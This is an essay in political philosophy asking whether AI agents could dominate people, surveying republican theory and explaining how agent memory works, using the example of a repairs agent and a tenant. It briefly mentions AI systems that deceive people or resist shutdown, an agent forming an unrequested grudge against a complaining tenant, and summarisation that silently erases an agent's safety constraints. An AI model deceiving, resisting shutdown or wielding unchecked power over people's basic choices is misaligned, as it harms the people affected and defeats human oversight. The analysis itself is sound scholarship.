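# Which capabilities would let AI agents themselves dominate people

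## What does it take to dominate a person?

In political philosophy, an agent dominates a person when it can interfere in that person's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. The idea belongs to republicanism, a tradition (unrelated to the American party) whose writers include Cicero, Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and many of the American founders. The Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship between a master (*dominus*) and a slave, and they thought of a free person as someone who had no master. Since the 1980s the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have led a revival of this tradition, and philosophers now apply it to marriages, workplaces, companies and states.

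The masters in this literature are people or bodies made up of people. Whether software could be a master is a newer question, and it has become a practical one now that companies deploy language-model agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps rather than only answering. Most writers have said no because they think AI systems have no will of their own. To judge that answer, we need to know what republicans require of a master.

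### Power that nobody uses

The standard example of domination is a slaveholder who happens to be kind. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the law lets him treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he mostly leaves them alone. Republicans think that a slave who studies this master's moods and learns to stay on his good side, and so suffers less interference, is better off but exactly as unfree as before. He would become freer if a change in law or custom reduced what the master could do to him. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, the view Isaiah Berlin made famous, the slave would grow freer by getting better at pleasing his master. The kind master's slaves would also have a good deal of freedom, and more than a cruel master's slaves.

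Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the example of an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking for or against the government. At election time the employer doesn't use this power, so the worker says what they like and no one is harmed. Pettit concludes that the worker had latitude of speech but not liberty of speech, because they spoke only with the employer's permission. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* makes the same point with an image from Berlin, who held that a choice is free when all its options are open doors, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at his own discretion. If he leaves them open, the person goes wherever they want, but only because he lets them.

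Critics have long suspected that talk of domination is really talk of risk. William Paley was perhaps the first to say so, arguing in 1785 that people want to be secure against interference and that a reliably kind master provides this. Republicans reply that improving a master's character and taking away his power both lower the odds of interference, but only taking away his power makes anyone freer. In his 2026 paper, Pettit separates two grounds for worry. One is the probability that the other party will interfere, which varies with their mood, and the other is the fact of being in their power, which remains however unlikely interference becomes. The argument rests on the slave example, so it gives readers who think a kindly owner's slaves really are fairly free no further reason to change their minds.

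### Pettit's definition

Most later writers start from the definition in Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. It need not exercise that capacity, as the *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) notes. The 2026 restatement keeps this structure, so that a person is dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. The hard part is specifying what counts as interfering, what "at will" means and which choices matter.

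Pettit describes four forms of interference. Suppose a worker wants to write to a newspaper. An employer could remove that option by blocking the letter, replace it with a worse one by docking a week's pay for sending it, or misrepresent it, either by falsely saying that the paper never prints such letters or by manipulating how the worker understands the option. A credible threat to do any of these is the fourth form. Offering the worker a bonus to keep quiet is not interference, provided they can turn it down, because they still have every option they had before.

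Some philosophers would count only the removal of an option as interference, on the ground that a penalised or misdescribed option is still available. Pettit follows Berlin in also counting penalties and misrepresentation. On this view, a party with no physical force and no money to withhold can still interfere with people if it controls what they believe about their options.

"At will" replaces the older word "arbitrary", which has caused much confusion. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, meaning one that nothing checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests that the acts themselves are unfair or unreasonable. A slaveholder who gave only fair and sensible orders would never interfere arbitrarily, but his power to interfere would still be arbitrary. Readers who confuse the two conclude that one must settle what is just before one can say who dominates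 whom. Pettit wants the definition to be descriptive, and he now tends to write "uncontrolled" instead, meaning that nothing outside the power's holder reliably checks it.

A slave may learn to predict his master's moods, but the master's power over him remains just as uncontrolled. Discretion, however, can be controlled. The US Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, wide discretion over policy, but the bank has to answer for how it serves publicly known goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks inner restraint reduces domination only when it is an inhibition so deep that it disables the power holder, as a neurosis might. A sincere resolution to behave well falls far short of that.

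Republicans disagree about what kind of outside check on power is enough. Frank Lovett, the school's other main theorist of domination, argues that rules are enough if everyone concerned knows them and someone reliably enforces them. He imagines a privileged group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges apply them. On his account, this reduces the domination of everybody else, even though they had no say in the rules. Pettit's condition is stricter because the people subject to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to hand it over sooner, he is following her instructions, so he does not dominate her. On both accounts, a power with neither kind of check is uncontrolled.

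### Which choices, and how much protection

Pettit separates the domination of a choice, which may be a minor evil, from the domination of a person. A stranger who can take the last seat in a café has unchecked power over another customer's choice, but if every such power counted as domination, the word would lose its force. Dominating a person involves the choices they need to be able to make to live well in their society, which Pettit calls the basic liberties (here also "basic choices"). His examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, getting access to material resources and entering contracts. In the handbook chapter he adds changing one's job. The list depends on time and place, since people needed different choices to function in ancient Rome than they need in a society that runs on computers.

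Nobody can be perfectly protected, even in basic choices, so Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have good reason, not on how they feel, so a timid person who cringes before a harmless neighbour passes it, and a slave fails it even if he defiantly stares his owner down. The protection doesn't always have to come from law. If the prospect of disgrace is plainly enough to keep a rich man from bullying his neighbours, they pass the test.

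Marilyn Friedman, a feminist critic of Pettit, thinks that this account still counts too many people as dominating others. A persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings, and a carer who would never hurt a patient could push them down the stairs. On this account, both dominate others even if they never use these capacities. Friedman would reserve the word for actual or attempted interference. But Victoria Costa has pointed out that a wife who escapes her husband's interference by flattering and avoiding him would then not count as dominated, although the theory was built to explain cases like hers. The better answer to Friedman is that a capacity matters less when using it carries a serious penalty. Where the law punishes assault and fraud, and victims can actually invoke it, the carer and the persuasive person cannot interfere at will.

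Domination comes in degrees. For Pettit, the degree depends on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the holder of power to interfere, how much harm the holder could do, and whether the power lasts or rests on a momentary advantage, like a mugger's. Dorothea Gädeke would not always count a mugger as a dominator.

Lovett holds that domination also requires dependence, as Blunt (2015) summarises in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*. A person is dependent when leaving the relationship would mean unreasonable losses, even if they could leave. Their exit cost is what they would lose by walking away or going to another provider. A worker who can get an equally good job next week has little to fear from being fired, and on Lovett's account probably does not depend on the employer enough to be dominated. The legal power to fire matters far more when the employer is the only one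 in town. Some theorists doubt that exit cost is a separate condition, since power over someone may just consist in controlling things they can't get elsewhere. Either way, the two remedies are to put a check on the power or to make it easier to leave.

### Why the weather does not dominate

Republicans hold that to be dominated is to depend on another's will. A drought therefore does not dominate a farmer, even though it can ruin him more thoroughly than any landlord, because it has no will. Illness, poverty and ignorance still matter to republicans because they take choices away from people and make them vulnerable to domination by others. A sick man, for example, may fall under the power of the person who controls his medicine.

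Pettit treats markets in the same way. Markets as such need not involve domination, and well-ordered ones might reduce it. But people who cannot meet their basic needs may have to accept an employer who can do as he likes with them. The employer then dominates them, and the economic arrangement, in Pettit's terms, facilitates the domination.

Other theorists locate domination in the social structure itself. Alex Gourevitch, drawing on nineteenth-century American labour radicals, argues that workers who own no land or tools, and so must work for someone, are unfree even before they have a particular boss. Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan look to laws and norms that give some people lower standing. For a structural theorist, an algorithm that sets warehouse workers' hours could be part of a system that dominates them even if they have no master. The question of whether an AI agent could itself be the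 master arises only on Pettit's and Lovett's views, which require the dominator to be a particular person or thing.

A dominator does not have to be human. Pettit counts states, companies and town councils as agents that can dominate, and his account of agency is minimal. A system is an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal across a range of changing circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents make plans, like a council that watches for dangers on the roads and beaches and works out what to do about each. Others only follow plans, like a team of lifeguards with drills for riptides and cramp. Pettit used to deny that such a team had a will, but in the 2026 paper he drops that restriction for the sake of argument. He writes that even the lifeguards could dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Lovett's formulation seems more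 demanding, because it requires a dominator to have a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires.

### Knowing one's own power

A person can be dominated without knowing it. On Pettit's account, someone who learns years later that a colleague could have ended their career at any time was unfree all along. But Pettit holds that the dominating agent must be aware of its power to interfere. A man who has inherited the deeds to his neighbour's house but never opened the envelope has the material means to evict her. Until he knows this, he has what Pettit calls a material power of interfering, but not a power of interference in the full sense.

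The condition is there to meet an objection. Niko Kolodny, building on Thomas Simpson, argues that if unused power is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated, because some group of other people could always band together against them. Pettit answers that a group might be able to form and gain power over someone even though no agent can interfere with that person now. In his example, a person walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer if each of them knows that the rest would back him up in mocking or ejecting the newcomer, but not if none of them knows this, even though their numbers and ill will are the same.

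Kolodny replies first that ignorance is hardly an external constraint. He has a point, since Pettit firmly insists elsewhere that checks must come from outside. Pettit's best defence is that someone unaware of a power does not yet have it, so there is nothing for ignorance to check. Kolodny also replies that such power is likely to come to light. Pettit grants this, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise. The awareness condition therefore gives the weaker party little protection. The man with the envelope could come to dominate his neighbour just by opening it, without any change in her own situation.

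These conditions suggest what to ask about a candidate dominator, meaning something that meets enough of them that the charge of domination cannot be dismissed without argument. Does it have a will, in the sense that it pursues goals as circumstances change? Does it know that it has the power to interfere? Does that power reach people's basic choices, such as working, speaking and making contracts, and how hard would it be for them to escape it? Does anything outside the candidate reliably check the power?

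## Why have AI systems been judged unable to dominate, and what would change that?

The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022) make a republican argument that software cannot dominate anyone. *Rule by Automation* defends automating decisions that officials make using their own judgement when they administer, enforce or adjudicate the law. Some governments already use red-light cameras to issue tickets, machine-learning programs to look for tax fraud, and algorithms to make decisions about bail and parole. Sparks and Jayaram grant that such systems can be opaque or biased and can obscure who is responsible, but they think automation makes people freer in the republican sense because it leaves fewer of them at the mercy of an official.

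### The argument for automated officials

The argument starts from an old complaint about the rule of law, that somebody has to decide which law covers a case, what its words mean and what should happen next. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of police searches based on "reasonable suspicion". Suppose all citizens had an equal say in adopting this standard, accept the reasons for it and can contest any search. The standard is still vague, so the authorities will often defer to the officer who applied it. To that extent, a person walking down the street is subject to the officer's will.

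Pettit thinks this kind of discretion need not dominate anyone. He accepts it when people can contest decisions and punish abuses, when officials are trustworthy by local standards, when citizens have equal influence over the laws, and when the laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. In his view, someone who loses out under these conditions has suffered bad luck, not a malign will. Sparks and Jayaram answer that republicans never worried only about malign wills, since even a kind slaveholder dominates his slaves. They add that trust in officials is hard to secure in practice. Pettit could reply that laws cannot work unless somebody exercises discretion, but Sparks and Jayaram think automation shows otherwise.

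Sparks and Jayaram make three claims about automated systems. First, the systems are not agents and have no will or intentions, so on Pettit's conception they cannot dominate. Second, they follow rules with no room for discretion, which makes their decisions consistent and, if the systems are transparent enough, predictable, so people can plan their lives around them. Third, nobody's fate depends on a system's mood or on whether they showed it enough deference, which helps people pass the eyeball test. Kolodny has pointed out that inherited laws have an advantage over new ones, because we have no continuing social relations with the dead and so they cannot be our superiors. Sparks and Jayaram compare machines to these dead lawmakers and argue that machines can't be our superiors either.

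An AI agent would need both a will and discretion before it could dominate anyone. A system with no will cannot dominate people, however erratic it is, for the same reason that a drought cannot. A system with no discretion might have a will and still not dominate, provided that the people affected control the rules it follows, as Andrea controls what Bob does with her key. The claim about moods mostly follows from the claims about will and discretion.

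Sparks and Jayaram think AI's lack of a will has a drawback as well as benefits. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, and they attribute this unease to the role of blame. A convicted person can resent a harsh judge, and because the judge is open to that resentment, the person has a kind of moral hold over someone more powerful. The person can criticise a sentencing program, but resenting it makes no sense. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram concede that this would be false of highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a scenario they call remote from their present concerns. The paper appeared in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

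### What happens when the rules are vague

Sparks and Jayaram say that their argument covers everything from simple rules to highly complicated calculations. But they explain it with a simple loan program that compares an applicant's details with a standard of creditworthiness and gives an answer. This works only if somebody has already written the standard in a form that a computer can check, which leaves the program nothing to decide.

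A bank can tell a language-model agent to approve applicants who seem likely to repay. That instruction doesn't settle whether a nurse between jobs qualifies, so the model has to decide, much as a police officer has to decide what counts as reasonable suspicion. The claim that automated systems have no discretion therefore fails for language models when they are given a vague standard, whether or not they have a will. The ability to work with vague standards is a large part of what makes these models useful. The bank could reduce the model's discretion by writing more detailed instructions, but that would make the agent more like the kind of program that Sparks and Jayaram had in mind.

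Language models can also be inconsistent. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes, following the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others, that slightly rewording a question can make a language model behave very differently. An AI loan agent might therefore give different answers to two applicants with identical finances because they wrote different covering letters. This would be unfair, perhaps maddening, but an agent with no will would not be dominating the applicants. Applicants who knew about the inconsistency would have reason to choose every word carefully, a little like a slave studying his master's moods, but farmers study the sky just as carefully without deferring to it.

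Some republicans don't think that domination requires a will. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao, whom Sparks and Jayaram discuss alongside Gädeke, holds that the wrong of slavery lies in a law that declares one person the subordinate of another. A caste system does the same to its lower castes even if nobody rules them on a whim. Sparks and Jayaram accept that if this is right, republicans have no special reason to prefer machines to officials. For Pettit and Lovett, though, whether AI agents could dominate people depends on whether they could have a will.

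### Algorithms with human masters

Several writers do find domination in algorithms, but they identify people as the dominators. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) examines ride-hailing and food-delivery companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Software can assign each job, set the time allowed and the rate of pay, and choose the route. A few human managers may oversee thousands of drivers, who have little direct contact with anyone from the company, so to a driver it can look as though the computer is the boss.

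Muldoon and Raekstad define algorithmic domination as subjection to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, wholly or in part. "Directly" means that the algorithm's instructions reach the worker without a person first interpreting them or deciding on them. Under this definition, the algorithm operates the power, but the owners and managers hold it. They count as a single group agent because they coordinate through shared beliefs and joint intentions. They control what workers know, decide who does which tasks and how, and assess, reward and punish workers, as bosses did before there were apps. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the software augments this old power rather than creating a radically new one, although it lets bosses intervene in finer detail than a human supervisor could.

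Muldoon and Raekstad also argue that a platform cooperative could use algorithms to organise work without dominating anyone. This is a good test of whether software is only a tool. If drivers bought the company, kept its dispatch program and were no longer dominated, the program itself was not what had dominated them. The result might be different for an agent with goals that its new owners could not easily find or change. Muldoon and Raekstad allow that impersonal automated systems could dominate people in some cases, but they do not think delivery apps do.

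Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, examines AI systems used in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration, rather than platforms. Taken literally, the central claim is that these systems themselves have arbitrary power over citizens' basic liberties. For example, someone who does not get the healthcare they need may then be unable to find a job. But Maas also treats domination as a relation between two agents, and does not argue that an AI system is an agent. Maas attributes the decisions mainly to developers and deployers, and identifies the root cause as a legal system that gives citizens no way to make these companies listen. The argument works better as a claim that people dominate other people through AI systems.

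Sparks and Jayaram consider a similar claim, that an automated system only transmits the will of whoever set it up, as an objection to their own view. None of these writers says much about whether software might have a will of its own, and there was little reason to ask this about a dispatch algorithm.

### What would count as a will?

Republicans require fairly little for something to have a will. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List sets out three conditions for being an agent, building on a book that he and Pettit published in 2011. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that motivate it, which serve as its desires or goals, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List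 mentions that the book's motivating example of an agent is a robot, so the theory of agency that Pettit helped to write never excluded machines.

We can describe almost anything as having beliefs and desires, even a thermostat that "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, so List asks whether we can explain a thing's behaviour without such talk. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and they would struggle to explain it otherwise. List thinks this gives us a provisional reason to believe that firms really have goals. Nobody gains anything by ascribing goals to the collection of pedestrians who happen to be on a street. A later paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024), applies the same test to machines. A mechanical description is enough to explain a thermostat, and a description of which board position follows which is enough to explain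 a chess computer, so we need not ascribe beliefs or desires to either. An AI system would qualify if it were so complex that we could make sense of its behaviour only as the pursuit of goals.

That later paper is about free will, for which List adds two requirements. The agent must have alternatives to choose between, and its own beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. To meet the second requirement, the agent must be such that it would have acted otherwise without the goal, and would have acted the same way with the goal in slightly different circumstances. Republicans say that a master can interfere "at will", which is naturally read as requiring the same thing. Suppose that a loan agent refuses an application but would have approved it if one sentence had come before another. Its goals did not control the refusal, so it is hard to call the refusal an exercise of its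 will.

List distinguishes intentional agency from moral agency, which also requires the ability to reason about what one ought to do. Dominating others requires only intentional agency, since a slaveholder with no conscience still dominates the people he enslaves.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether language models are like libraries, which only pass on what people wrote, or like librarians, who have beliefs, desires and intentions. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has these attitudes if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of situations and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because we can't say on independent grounds when it will want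 to. But if we know that a friend likes coffee, we can predict that they will buy a cup tomorrow and won't want a fifth one today, which nobody could work out from the friend's atoms.

Lederman and Mahowald base their case for language models on examples like this one. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. In principle, the model's training data and internal weights could explain the answer, but nobody could work through that explanation in practice. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a historian of France, and most predictions based on that belief come true. Even a made-up claim can fit the pattern, because a model that wrongly says Lu teaches at Harvard may go on to say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if the model kept giving radically inconsistent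 answers about Lu, the explanation would fail, and a model that did so on every topic would have no beliefs at all. Lederman and Mahowald also point out that models can invent names for things and then use them. On standard theories, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something by it.

Not every philosopher accepts interpretationism, and it sets a low bar for having beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald note that rabbits, spiders and fish have them on this view and many others. They stress that having beliefs and desires doesn't imply consciousness, and they doubt that language models are conscious.

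If a will requires experience, AI agents that feel nothing have no will and cannot dominate anyone. But republicans already accept that something with no experiences of its own can dominate people. One of Pettit's examples is a town council, and few people think a council feels anything beyond what its councillors feel. One could reply that a council, unlike an AI agent, is made up of people who have experiences. That reply needs an argument that the members' experiences are what give the council a will, and List's three conditions don't include those experiences. The conditions that republicans actually use can be tested without settling the question of experience.

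### Representations and dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein require more than Lederman and Mahowald do. They ask whether a language model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has robust dispositions to act, of the kind we would explain by its goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do represent the world, because they meet each of the conditions drawn from competing philosophical theories of representation. Under these theories, internal states should carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support sensible reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent, and some process of selection should have produced them. One of their main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. Li's team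 then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model also did no worse on games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it can't simply have memorised the games.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is an open question whether current AI agents have dispositions to act. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails, as we would expect of something with a goal. But several features of current agents make it awkward to credit them with desires. Users set their goals, and each session starts afresh, so agents don't build up a stable set of beliefs. Training, the operator's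 instructions and the user's requests also all influence an agent's behaviour with no clear order of priority, so what look like goals may be a patchwork of competing tendencies. Goldstein and Levinstein take this last point from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current methods of training models to behave well produce only shallow dispositions.

The objection that users set the goals seems the weakest of these, since a hired overseer clearly has a will even though he gets his goals from the plantation owner. Instability is a more serious problem. Goldstein and Levinstein call it potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies that deserve further work. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday.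 Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the variation, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. If the first reply is right, each agent's will lasts only until its session ends, but if the second is right, everyone who uses the model is dealing with the same will.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that it is a mistake to look for one answer to whether a system is an agent. On his account, agency has five dimensions, and a system has a profile across them:

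- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek out certain states of the world and keep them in place.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone else's intervention, and to learn about the world instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another being's help.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that build on one another over a long period.
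- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which Dung ties to having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

Dung defines all of these without mentioning consciousness, partly because it is hard to study. He leaves open whether some forms of agency require it.

A bare language model has a goal in the minimal sense that we can best predict it by supposing that it aims to predict text accurately. But it lacks autonomy, because it does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt, and it lacks efficacy, because it only produces text. If a chatbot carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, that severely limits its ability to plan over longer periods. Dung is describing models without additions, and much of the work of building a language-model agent consists of adding what he finds missing, such as tools for acting on files and websites or notes it can read later.

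Some AI agents act only when prompted, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm has used this kind of dependence to argue that we should see people and machines as collaborators, with the people in charge. List replies that an agent may be dormant between prompts, much as an animal hibernates, and that some systems take on long tasks, like a drone that patrols a coastline and responds to threats nobody specified in advance. Republican theorists have a further reason to give this dependence little weight, because a loan officer who deals only with people who apply still has power over them.

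### Four features that would change the verdict

Four developments in AI agents would each make one of Sparks and Jayaram's claims harder to defend.

If an agent has lasting memory and goals, we can't say that its will disappears at the end of each session. Lasting power also dominates more than a momentary advantage does. An agent that forgets every applicant by evening has only a brief hold over each of them. If it remembered them and pursued the same aims next month, it could hold a grudge or notice that someone had complained before, and people would have reason to be careful when dealing with it.

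Whether a model's preferences stay the same across roles helps determine whose will it acts on. An operator can tell a model to play a strict loan officer in the morning and a cheerful shop assistant in the afternoon. If its preferences change completely with the role, they seem to belong to the role, and perhaps to whoever wrote it. Any that persist through every role are better candidates for being the model's own. Memory alone would not show that they are, because an agent could keep perfect records and still want whatever its latest instructions told it to want. Stable preferences would not give an agent a memory, but if every session had the same ones, a loan applicant would face much the same will each time, even if no session remembered the last.

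If no human reviews an agent's decisions, there may be nothing to check its power. A precise rule can itself limit much of what the agent does, but a vague one requires somebody who can look at how the agent applied it and change the result. An explanation from the agent isn't enough. Maas imagines a dictator who explains exactly when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects, which gives them more insight but no control. Sparks and Jayaram point out that letting people appeal to a human brings back human discretion, and suggest this may be a reason to automate appeals too. That makes sense if machines have no will, but if agents might have one, automating appeals could remove the only check on them.

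The remaining feature is gatekeeping, the power to decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, a service or a piece of information. An agent with a lasting will that nobody checks would not dominate someone if it could only arrange their holiday photographs, because its power would cover a few trivial choices and none of their basic ones. An agent that turns down job applications removes options that people need. An agent that decides what people learn about their options can misrepresent those options, which Pettit also counts as interference. Gatekeeping matters more when it is hard to go elsewhere, and an agent's stable preferences can make it harder. If twenty banks used the same model, and its preferences held in every role, an applicant who left one bank would be subject to the same will at the next.

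| If an agent had… | it would undermine the claim that… | because… |
|---|---|---|
| lasting memory and goals | automated systems have no will | the same aims would guide it from one session to the next |
| preferences stable across roles | automated systems have no will | its preferences would not just come with the part it was playing |
| freedom from human review | automated systems follow rules without discretion | it would decide what a vague rule means, and nobody could correct it |
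| gatekeeping power | nobody's fate depends on a system's mood | its preferences would affect whether people can work, borrow or find things out |

No single feature makes an agent a candidate dominator, and that includes gatekeeping, the last row of the table. Sparks and Jayaram already imagine automated systems that decide on parole and immigration, so their view allows for an agent in charge of something important. Gatekeeping by an agent that decides on loans, for example, undermines their claim about moods only if the agent also has something like moods, meaning preferences of its own that can affect the outcome.

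Pettit's requirement that a dominator know about its power probably doesn't add a fifth feature, because an agent could meet it so easily. Unlike the man who doesn't know he holds the deeds to his neighbour's house, an agent normally receives a description of the tools it can use, including any that approve or reject an application. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that language models represent the world, it would be odd to deny that they can represent what these tools let them do.

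### How this compares with a proposal to measure agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025) take a different approach but arrive at a similar list in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They are worried about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and they want regulators to measure an agent's agency separately from its intelligence. They propose three dimensions of agency, which they say appear most often in the literature. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and patterns of decision across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without continuous human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of stopping to ask. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when its first approach fails.

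Boddy and Joseph propose measuring rigidity, independence and persistence with probes like the ones in the Othello experiment, which would read each dimension from the model's internal activity. Matching controls, which they call "agency sliders", would push that activity in a chosen direction until the reading reached a target between –1 and 1. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might be set low on rigidity and independence but high on persistence, so that it works reliably and stays easy to redirect. Regulators could set limits for each industry, require tests before release, or ban agents above a certain level, and insurers could charge more for riskier settings. Boddy and Joseph present this as a proposal that still needs empirical validation, and they do not claim that the three dimensions are sufficient.

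Preference rigidity is very close to having preferences that are stable across roles. The other two, goal persistence and independent operation, match less well. An agent could score high on goal persistence by pursuing a goal stubbornly for an entire session, then forget the goal when the session ended. Independent operation measures whether the agent stops to ask, while review depends on whether anyone can correct what it does. An agent that never asked a question would score high on independent operation even if a person checked every decision before it took effect. An agent that asked for approval all day would score lower, but it would face weaker review if the person approving always clicked yes.

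Boddy and Joseph's list does not include gatekeeping, because they treat agency as a property of the system, and gatekeeping depends on where the system is used. The same model with the same slider settings might sort one company's holiday photographs and another company's job applications. They propose lower limits for sensitive uses, but they do not include the use in the measurement. To know whether an agent dominates people, a regulator would also need to look at what those people stand to lose if it refuses them, which a probe inside the model cannot measure.

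## Do AI agents remember people and pursue goals from one session to the next?

By default, a language model doesn't remember anyone from one session to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and later conversations don't change them. The model produces each reply from the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The software clears this window when a session ends, so the model has no record of that session in the next one.

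Developers give agents continuity by saving text and feeding it back in later. Suppose a firm that manages flats for landlords uses an AI agent to handle repair requests. On Monday a tenant named Helen reports a leak under her sink. The agent books a plumber for Wednesday and saves a note about it before the session ends. On Thursday a timer starts a new session. The software loads the firm's standing instructions and Monday's note into the empty context window, and the agent emails Helen to ask whether the plumber came. The model learned about the leak on Thursday by reading the note, as a substitute doctor learns about a patient from the chart, though Helen may feel that somebody has kept her in mind.

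### How an agent finds the right memory

After a few months the notes no longer fit in the context window, so the agent needs a way to choose which ones go into the prompt. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) developed an early and well-known method in *Generative Agents*. They filled a simulated village with twenty-five characters, all run by a model that then powered ChatGPT. The software recorded whatever a character saw or did as a dated sentence in a list called the memory stream.

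Summarising the whole list worked badly. When someone asked Isabella, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, a summary of everything she had done led to a bland answer about events and cleanliness. So the software gives each record a score instead:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each record on recency, importance and relevance. The recency score shrinks by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the record, so it falls to about 0.43 after a week and less than 0.03 after a month. The model rates each new record's importance from 1 to 10, giving cleaning a room a 2 and asking out a crush an 8. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the present situation. The software rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds them up, and puts the highest-scoring records into the context window until the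 window is full.

Under this scheme, an old quarrel can rank above a recent trivial exchange. Suppose Helen threatened last spring to report the letting agency to the council over a broken boiler, and yesterday she asked where to keep her bicycle. This morning she writes that the boiler has failed again. The threat might score 0 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, for a total of 1.7. The bicycle question might score 1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 1.2. The agent would then have the threat in view when it deals with the boiler. Retrieving a record also makes it count as recent again, so a grievance that keeps coming up stays near the top.

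The characters couldn't draw conclusions from their records alone. When a user asked a student named Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he picked the neighbour he passed most often. Park and colleagues therefore added a step called reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software showed the model the character's hundred latest records and asked what questions it could answer from them. The software then retrieved the records relevant to each question, asked the model for general insights, and saved these in the memory stream with pointers to the evidence. After reflecting, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

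Reflection would also let the repairs agent form an opinion of Helen. Its records might show that she wrote three times in a week, turned down a morning appointment and mentioned the council. The model could conclude from this that Helen is a difficult tenant, though nobody at the firm told it so. Park and colleagues report that their characters remember how a visitor behaved and then form opinions of that visitor. They also found that characters sometimes failed to retrieve the relevant memories or added invented details to the ones they had, so Helen could get a reputation for something she never did.

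The characters also draw up a plan for the day and break it into smaller actions, and these plans go into the memory stream too. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) notes that the planning step uses summaries of the character and of whatever it is observing, which could be another character. Users write goals in plain text. One user gave Isabella the intention to throw a Valentine's Day party, and over two days of game time she invited people, decorated the café and hosted five characters. To keep a character's personality constant, the software puts a short description of their name, age, traits and lifestyle into every prompt, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

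Commercial products combine the same elements in simpler ways. OpenAI has let ChatGPT save facts about its users since 2024, and in 2025 also let it draw on past conversations and carry out scheduled tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, keeps its memory in text files on the user's computer and runs at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing.

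When a single run grows too long for the context window, many agents replace the older part with a summary, and the model then depends on what the summary kept. A survey of long-running agents, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), cites a paper by Shiyang Chen on how this compaction can silently erase an agent's safety constraints. A summary of Helen's case could keep her threat but lose the firm's rule against penalising people who complain.

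### Records, goals and policies

An agent can keep a record of Helen, keep a goal, or keep a policy towards her, and these affect her differently.

If the repairs agent keeps no memory between sessions, its response to Helen's request on Monday depends on the message she sends that day. A polite message may get a better answer than a rude one, but nothing she writes this week can hurt her in the autumn.

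If the agent keeps records of past repairs, Helen mostly benefits. She doesn't have to explain the boiler's history every time, and a fourth breakdown may lead the agent to replace it.

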